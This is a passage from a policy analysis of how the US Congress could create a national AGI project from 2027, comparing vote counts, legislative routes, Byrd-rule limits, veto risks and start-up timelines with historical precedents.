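A contract program could pass with most of its votes coming from either party. If all 173 House Republicans and 44 Senate Republicans supported it, it would need only 45 of the 260 House Democrats and 16 of the 56 Senate Democrats. But Democratic leaders would control the floor and would be reluctant to schedule a bill that most of their members opposed.

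The leaders would more likely start with their own party and lose its left wing. If 100 House Democrats refused to vote for any program to build AGI, the other 160 would need 58 Republicans, about a third of that party's House members. If 15 Senate Democrats refused, the other 41 would need 19 Republicans. Trump's endorsement could bring in enough Republicans, but each concession to win back progressives, such as a safety board that could stop training, would risk losing his support.

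Some Republicans with experience of such bargains are also leaving the Senate after the midterms. John Cornyn lost his primary and Susan Collins lost to a Democrat, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026), while Mitch McConnell and Steve Daines are retiring. All four voted for the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022. Democrats now need fewer Republican votes than they did then, but the remaining Republicans may be harder to persuade.

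House Democrats could pass Sanders's public ownership bill alone if they lost no more than 42 members, but that is far from certain for a plan to transfer half the industry. In the Senate, all 56 members of the Democratic caucus would have to support it, along with four Republicans. Hawley is the obvious Republican to approach because he was willing to ask about nationalization, but asking for options is a much smaller commitment than voting to take the shares. The bill would also require Trump to choose the commission's members from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker, both of whom will be Democrats. That alone might lead him to veto it, and an override looks out of reach.

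A forced merger of the labs has no natural coalition, though the groups agree that AI is too important to ignore. Race supporters might accept a merger if they thought separate labs would lose to China, but most have so far asked for contracts and faster construction. Sanders's bill protects competition among the labs, supporters of a pause do not want AGI, and free-market Republicans oppose forcing companies to merge.

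The most promising bargain would build on equity, the one form of government control that both Trump and Sanders have favored. Labs that accepted large federal contracts could give the government a stake of perhaps 10 percent, as Intel did. Trump could present this as a deal for taxpayers, while Democrats could put the stakes in a public fund and insist on outside evaluators at each contractor. Sanders might well reject 10 percent as too little, but Democrats could accept it. To keep the support of free-market Republicans, the sponsors would probably have to impose nothing on companies outside the program. Such a bill could plausibly get 60 votes in the Senate, but any lab that declined the contract could keep competing with the government to build AGI.

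## Possible legislative routes and how long each would take

Even a bill with 60 votes in the Senate could take from a week to two years, depending on the route its sponsors choose. The dates below are estimates that assume work starts in December 2026, and they go only as far as the president's signature.

| Route | Votes needed | Likely signature | What it cannot carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone bill | House majority, 60 in the Senate | Late 2027 to autumn 2028 | Nothing in particular |
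| Annual defense bill (NDAA) | House majority, 60 in the Senate | This month, or December 2027 | Money |
| Reconciliation | Simple majorities | Mid-March 2027 at the earliest, more likely summer | Rules with little or no effect on the budget |
| Emergency bill | House majority, 60 in the Senate | One to seven weeks after a shock | Whatever members cannot settle in that time |

### A standalone bill

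A standalone bill can contain everything the project needs. If its sponsors introduced it in the first week of January 2027, the new committees could hold hearings in February and March, after organizing. If the committees then voted in the spring, the House before the August recess and the Senate in the autumn, the bill would reach the president around December.

Any of these steps can be delayed, and dividing the bill among committees makes delay more likely. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) reports that every House committee with jurisdiction over part of the American Leadership in AI Act would have to vote on its own sections, and describes the bill as something of a placeholder until January. An AGI bill would also have to compete for floor time with health care and the Iran war, which ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused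 on boosting healthcare* (2026) describes as House Democrats' early priorities.

A bill not enacted by the summer of 2028 would overlap with the presidential campaign, and it would expire on 3 January 2029 if still not enacted. The rules allow almost anything in a standalone bill, but the Constitution requires tax measures to begin in the House, so Sanders would need a House version of his one-time tax on AI companies.

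### The annual defense bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization act 65 years in a row, according to Goss in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI count the act among the few bills Congress must pass each year. The fiscal 2026 act included nearly two dozen AI provisions.

The NDAA is reliable but slow. The table counts the days from the point when both armed services committees had approved their drafts.

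| Fiscal year | Both committees had approved | President signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22 June 2022 | 23 December 2022 | 184 |
| 2024 | 22 June 2023 | 22 December 2023 | 183 |
| 2025 | 13 June 2024 | 23 December 2024 | 193 |
| 2026 | 15 July 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 156 |
| 2027 | 15 June 2026 | Still pending | 173 by 5 December 2026 |

Much of this time is spent waiting. Individual senators' objections held up the fiscal 2026 bill for more than a month, Fox News reported. Once negotiators agreed, they released a final text of more than 3,000 pages, according to MeriTalk, and Trump signed it 11 days later.

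The quickest route is to add a provision during those last days, when leaders can insert text that neither chamber has debated and few members will find it in time to object. If the leaders of both parties wanted an AGI program this month, they could write one into the fiscal 2027 bill. But they have no public draft to use, so a study like the one Harrigan proposed is a more realistic addition.

The next chance is the fiscal 2028 bill. The committees would probably vote on it between May and July 2027, and the president would sign it in December. Sponsors who missed the committee votes could still try to add their provision to the final text, but they would need the consent of any other committees that handle its subjects. A president's support is not enough to get a provision in. Negotiators left the proposal to override state AI laws out of the fiscal 2026 bill even though Trump backed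 it.

This year's bill has also been unusually partisan. The House Armed Services Committee approved the House version 44–12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in a 50–46 vote, in protest at the Iran war (Washington Examiner, *Senate Democrats block defense policy bill in protest of renewed Iran war*, 2026). The House passed its version 216–212 on 22 July, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* lists no Senate vote since.

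House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification bill, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). An AGI program inside this NDAA would have to wait for the two parties to settle their disputes over a war and an election law. The House version contains the long renewal of the Defense Production Act, to 2031, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026), so the president's existing powers over AI companies partly depend on the same disputes.

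The NDAA authorizes spending but provides no money, so the project would still need an appropriation. Defense appropriations have been late too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that in fiscal 2025 the military operated under stopgap funding for a full year for the first time.

The defense total may also shrink. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, reports that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee is talking about a cap of $1 trillion, down from $1.15 trillion in this year's bill. A project costing $128 billion a year would take nearly 13 percent of that, and the armed services would resist it.

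### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Reconciliation begins with a budget resolution, which both chambers adopt by simple majority and the president does not sign. The resolution instructs certain committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. Their work becomes a single bill, which the Senate can debate for only 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it.

In 2021, Democrats adopted a budget resolution on 5 February and used reconciliation to pass the American Rescue Plan, which President Biden signed on 11 March. A bill creating an AGI project on the same schedule in 2027 would become law in mid-March, but Democrats controlled both the White House and Congress in 2021. A Democratic Congress would first have to negotiate with a Republican president, and presidents have vetoed four reconciliation bills.

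The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, limits what the bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision as "extraneous" if it meets one of six tests:

- It does not change spending or revenue.
- It increases the deficit when the committee responsible has not met its budget instructions.
- It falls outside that committee's jurisdiction.
- It changes spending or revenue, but only as an incidental result of a policy that is mainly about something else.
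- It increases the deficit in years after the period the bill covers, usually ten years.
- It changes Social Security.

The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision breaks the Byrd rule. If the presiding officer upholds an objection, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill survives. Keeping the provision takes 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* counts 83 such objections between 1985 and 2022, 73 of which succeeded at least in part. Senators rejected 60 of 69 requests to waive the rule. These numbers understate the rule's effect because drafters usually show their text to the parliamentarian beforehand and remove whatever would fail.

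No parliamentarian has ruled on a national AGI project. The likely results would be roughly these:

| Provision | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Money for chips, contracts and salaries | Stays | It directly changes spending |
| Loans for data centers and power plants | Stays | The expected losses are spending |
| Safety conditions on labs that take the money | Probably stays | They are terms of the payment |
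| Taking model weights and compensating the owner | Doubtful | The compensation costs money, but the main purpose is control |
| Ban on outside training runs | Falls | Any fines would be incidental |
| Antitrust exemption | Falls | It has almost no effect on the budget |
| Secrecy rules | Falls | They have almost no effect on the budget |

The route in the third row has a precedent. In 2025, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban on state AI rules as a condition on federal broadband money, and the parliamentarian allowed that version in the reconciliation bill, though senators later voted to remove it. Democrats could similarly require outside evaluators at every lab that accepted a federal contract, but labs that refused the money would not be bound by the condition.

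Reconciliation therefore suits a contract program and could pay for a merger that another law had authorized, but it could hardly create the merger itself. A Senate majority could overrule the parliamentarian and include every provision in the bill, but that would weaken the filibuster for all future reconciliation bills, a step Senate leaders have so far avoided.

Republicans could also try to pass a reconciliation bill before January, though McDougall thought after the midterms that this was unlikely. In CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"* (2026), published on 18 November, Senate Majority Leader John Thune would not say whether his party had the votes for a large defense package. If Republicans are unsure of those votes, they are unlikely to add a disputed AI program.

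### An emergency bill

After a shock, the administration would send Congress a draft and party leaders would negotiate it directly, skipping most committee work. They would probably put the result into an existing bill that had already passed one chamber. The House can vote the same day under a special rule. It can also suspend its rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars amendments but requires a two-thirds vote.

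The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if nobody objects. A single opponent can force the majority to go through cloture twice, and each round requires a petition, a day's wait and a vote, followed by up to 30 more hours of debate. This takes about a week even when far more than 60 senators support the bill. If the House sends its text as an amendment to a bill the Senate has already passed, the Senate can skip the first round and save several days.

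If Congress moved as fast as it did on the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, a shock on 1 March 2027 would lead to a law on 15 April. The rules would allow that law to include a merger. But members with a week to read a bill tend to accept money and temporary powers more easily than a permanent change in who owns an industry.

### If the president vetoes the bill

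All four routes end with the president, who can veto the bill or, if Congress adjourns during the ten days he has to decide, block it by leaving it unsigned. Congress can override a veto quickly, as it did in nine days with Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 defense bill, but finding the votes is difficult. Bloomberg Tax's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026) judged in June that a Democratic Congress almost certainly could not override Trump. The Democrats have since won large majorities, but they would still need the votes of 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

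Overriding a veto would also achieve little, because a national AGI project depends on the president's cooperation more than most laws do, and he would be directing a project he had opposed. He could leave its top posts empty, fill them slowly, or decline to enforce its rules, as Trump did with the TikTok law.

CFR's *Midterm elections are eight months away* argues that under divided government, the side whose consent is necessary has the upper hand. When a president can act alone, Congress has to find the votes to stop him. A large AGI project needs money from Congress, which puts Congress in the stronger position. But Trump could sign a few contracts or delay a rival's model without Congress, so he could start on his own terms and negotiate later.

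### From signature to a working project

After a law is signed, the organization it creates still needs time to start working. The table shows this delay for five programs. In the first three rows, the delay ends on the day the body opened or took over. In the last two, it ends on the day the body made its first large payment or award.

| Program | President signed | Began work | Days | What already existed |
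|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | 25 November 2002 | 24 January 2003 | 60 | 22 federal agencies |
| NASA | 29 July 1958 | 1 October 1958 | 64 | NACA's laboratories and staff |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1 August 1946 | 1 January 1947 | 153 | The Army's bomb project |
| Bank rescue | 3 October 2008 | 28 October 2008 | 25 | Treasury staff and a plan |
| CHIPS grants | 9 August 2022 | 15 November 2024 | 829 | No grant office |

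Four of the five could begin within about five months because they took over staff who were already doing the work. But an opening date can make a merger look faster than it was. Homeland Security did not receive most of its agencies until 1 March 2003, 96 days after the signing, and the Government Accountability Office kept the department's reorganization on its list of high-risk programs for more than a decade.

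An AGI project would probably take longer to start than NASA did, but less time than the CHIPS program. If the labs kept their staff and worked under contract, the government would need only a small office to start. If the government had to choose among competing applications for new data centers, as the Commerce Department did with chip plants, the first large award could come after the takeoff was over.

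**Confirmations** can add months. The Senate confirmed NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, 17 days after Eisenhower signed the law. Truman appointed the first atomic energy commissioners while the Senate was in recess, so they could take over the bomb project in January 1947. After a much longer fight than Glennan's, the Senate confirmed their chairman, David Lilienthal, in April.

A president today could rarely make recess appointments as Truman did, because the Senate holds brief sessions during its breaks and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it is in session when it does so. Confirmations have taken around six months on average in recent administrations. Since 2025 the Senate has been able to confirm many lower-ranking nominees in one vote, but the majority decides when to hold it. *Democratic leaders outline agenda after sweeping Congress in midterms* (Reed and Freeman, 2026)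 lists challenging Trump's nominees among the new majority's plans.

The statute could avoid this delay by letting an official whom the Senate has already confirmed serve as interim head. In 2008 the Treasury put an interim official, Neel Kashkari, in charge of the bank rescue three days after Bush signed the law.

**A court injunction** is the larger risk for a forced merger. A judge blocked Truman's steel seizure 21 days after it began, but Truman had acted without a statute. An AGI project created by Congress would be much safer from an injunction. If the law lets owners sue for compensation, courts generally won't stop the taking, so the government could use a lab's data center while the lab disputed the price. The Supreme Court restated this principle in 2019.

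Congress could strengthen the government's position by copying a 1931 land law, which gives the government title as soon as it files a declaration and deposits the estimated price. A lab would have a better chance of winning a quick injunction with a First Amendment claim, particularly against secrecy rules or a ban on outside training. Congress can shorten such cases but not prevent them. The TikTok law sent all challenges straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, and the Supreme Court still did not rule until 268 days after Biden signed it.

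### Adding up the time

The total time from the event that persuades Congress to a working project has four parts:

total time = drafting + passage + funding + start-up

Drafting is the time from the event to the first bill, passage is the time from the first bill to the signature, funding is the time from the signature to the appropriation, and start-up is the time from the appropriation to a working body. Each figure below comes from an actual law or program. The cases combine these delays, though no single program had all of them.

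| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 21 days (USA PATRIOT Act) | 58 days (Atomic Energy Act) | 192 days (Space Act) |
| Passage | 24 days (USA PATRIOT Act) | 302 days (Atomic Energy Act) | 410 days (Homeland Security Act) |
| Funding | 16 days (Lend-Lease) | 187 days (aid to Ukraine and Israel, 2023–24) | 585 days (chip program) |
| Start-up | 60 days (Homeland Security) | 153 days (Atomic Energy Commission) | 421 days (the same 153, plus 268 for an injunction) |
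| **Total** | **121 days, or 4.0 months** | **700 days, or 23.0 months** | **1,608 days, or 52.8 months** |
| Total with the money in the statute | 105 days, or 3.4 months | 513 days, or 16.9 months | 1,023 days, or 33.6 months |

The fast case takes four months, which fits within a 12-month window. The middle case takes 23 months, so it fits within a 24-month window but not a 12-month one. The slow case takes more than four years, which is too long for either window.

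The longest stage differs in each case. In the fast case, start-up takes half the time, so an administration that expected an emergency should prepare an office and contracts before it worried about votes. In the middle case, passage takes the longest, at 43 percent of the time. In the slow case, funding takes the longest, at 36 percent, although passage alone would exceed a 12-month window and the injunction would take up most of one.

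Putting the money in the statute saves only 16 days in the fast case. In the middle case it saves six months, but the project would still miss a 12-month window by five months. In the slow case the project would still miss a 24-month window by almost ten months. The full saving depends on the money not slowing the bill down, and the chip program's sponsors had to drop their funding to get the first law passed. If adding the money delayed the middle case's bill by more than 187 days, sponsors would do better to pass the bill and the funding separately.

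Suppose the persuading event happens on 15 January 2027. The project would open on 16 May 2027 in the fast case and on 15 December 2028 in the middle case, five weeks before the next president takes office. In the slow case, the president would sign the bill on 8 September 2028 and the project would open in June 2031. If the signing were delayed by another four months, the bill would die because the Congress would have ended.

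These totals are probably too low for a forced merger. The fast case is based on a surveillance law and a department made from existing agencies, neither of which took a company from its owners. All three cases also count only the time until the project opens, and a project that opens one month before the window closes has almost no time to change how anyone trains a model. But the parts can overlap, because officials can recruit staff and negotiate contracts while Congress is still debating, as long as they do not commit money they lack. The bank rescue made its first payments 43 days after Lehman failed, less than half the time of the fast case, partly because of the Treasury's preparations.

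### Ways to shorten it

| Method | Saving in the middle case | Price in scrutiny | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill drafted in advance | Up to 58 days | Members may first see it in a crisis | Low |
| Powers that start at a capability threshold | 360 days, or 547 with the money | Members approve powers before they know the circumstances | Moderate |
| Temporary powers | Part of the 302 days | The main debate comes after the powers are in use | Low to moderate |
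| Executive action that Congress ratifies later | Most of the 700 days, for contracts only | Congress votes on something already under way | High |

A **bill drafted in advance** would take the least effort of these routes. Since the 1950s, the White House has kept secret drafts of emergency orders and messages to Congress for use in a nuclear war or similar disaster. It could add an AGI bill to them. If the administration kept the bill secret, members of Congress would have only days to review months of work, and nobody outside the administration would have checked it for mistakes. Publishing the bill would improve it but give the labs months to organize against it. Publishing the sections on contracts, hiring and compensation while withholding the security details seems a fair compromise. Officials would need to update the technical definitions every few months.

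Drafting early saves little by itself, however, because the middle case would still take 642 days.

A **trigger law** would save much more time because Congress would pass it in advance, with powers that took effect only when AI reached a specified capability. In the middle case, only the 153 days of start-up would then remain, provided Congress had also set aside the money. Congress did something similar in 2003, when it provided $5.6 billion, available for up to ten years, to buy drugs and vaccines that companies had not yet developed, for use against biological weapons.

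Since *Field v. Clark*, an 1892 tariff case, the Supreme Court has accepted laws that take effect when the president finds that a stated condition has been met. Such a law would have to describe the condition clearly enough for a court to check it. Harrigan's amendment, filed in the U.S. House in June, would have the Pentagon define tiers of AGI by what systems can do, including whether they can do research that produces more powerful AI. Congress could write a law that takes effect when the president finds that a system has reached one of those tiers.

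The main weakness of this approach is that the trigger is hard to measure. Suppose the powers began when AI progress at a lab reached twice its historical rate. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about two, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, the president could have declared the threshold crossed and the lab could have disputed it in court. A lab that wanted to avoid the trigger could also hide its best results or stop running the test.

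Whoever certifies the trigger therefore holds much of the power. Letting the president certify it alone would be fastest, but also the easiest to distrust. A better design might also require a finding by outside evaluators, and have the powers expire after 90 days unless Congress voted to continue them. Members would then vote with the facts available, but a filibuster could block the extension and shut the project down in its third month. Congress could prevent this by guaranteeing in the original law that the extension would get a simple-majority vote.

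Congress would still have to pass a trigger law without the shock that makes other bills move quickly. If a member introduced one on 3 January 2027 and it moved at the pace of the Atomic Energy Act, the president would sign it on 1 November.

**Temporary powers** make it easier for unsure members to vote for a bill, as the expiry dates in the USA PATRIOT Act did. Nobody knows how many of the 302 days this would save. However, it postpones the hardest debate until the project has employees, contractors and secrets to protect. Congress repeatedly renewed several of the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers, and some lasted almost two decades. A 268-day injunction would also take up more than a third of a two-year law's term.

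The fastest route is for the **president to act first** and ask Congress for approval afterwards. In the spring of 1861, Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports and enlarged the army while Congress was away. Congress approved his military orders that August, and the Supreme Court upheld the blockade by 5–4 in 1863. Truman also reported his steel seizure to Congress and invited it to act, but Congress did nothing and he lost in court within two months.

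For an AGI project, this method would work best for steps the president can already take, such as contracts, voluntary agreements and priority orders. Congress could later add money and a permanent office. Taking a lab's weights without authority would be risky, because Congress might never vote to approve it. Without that approval, the government would have to return the files, compensate the owner and explain what it had learned from them. Congress can approve many past acts of the executive, but it cannot retroactively make a lab's refusal a crime. A lab confident of winning in court could therefore refuse to comply until Congress voted.
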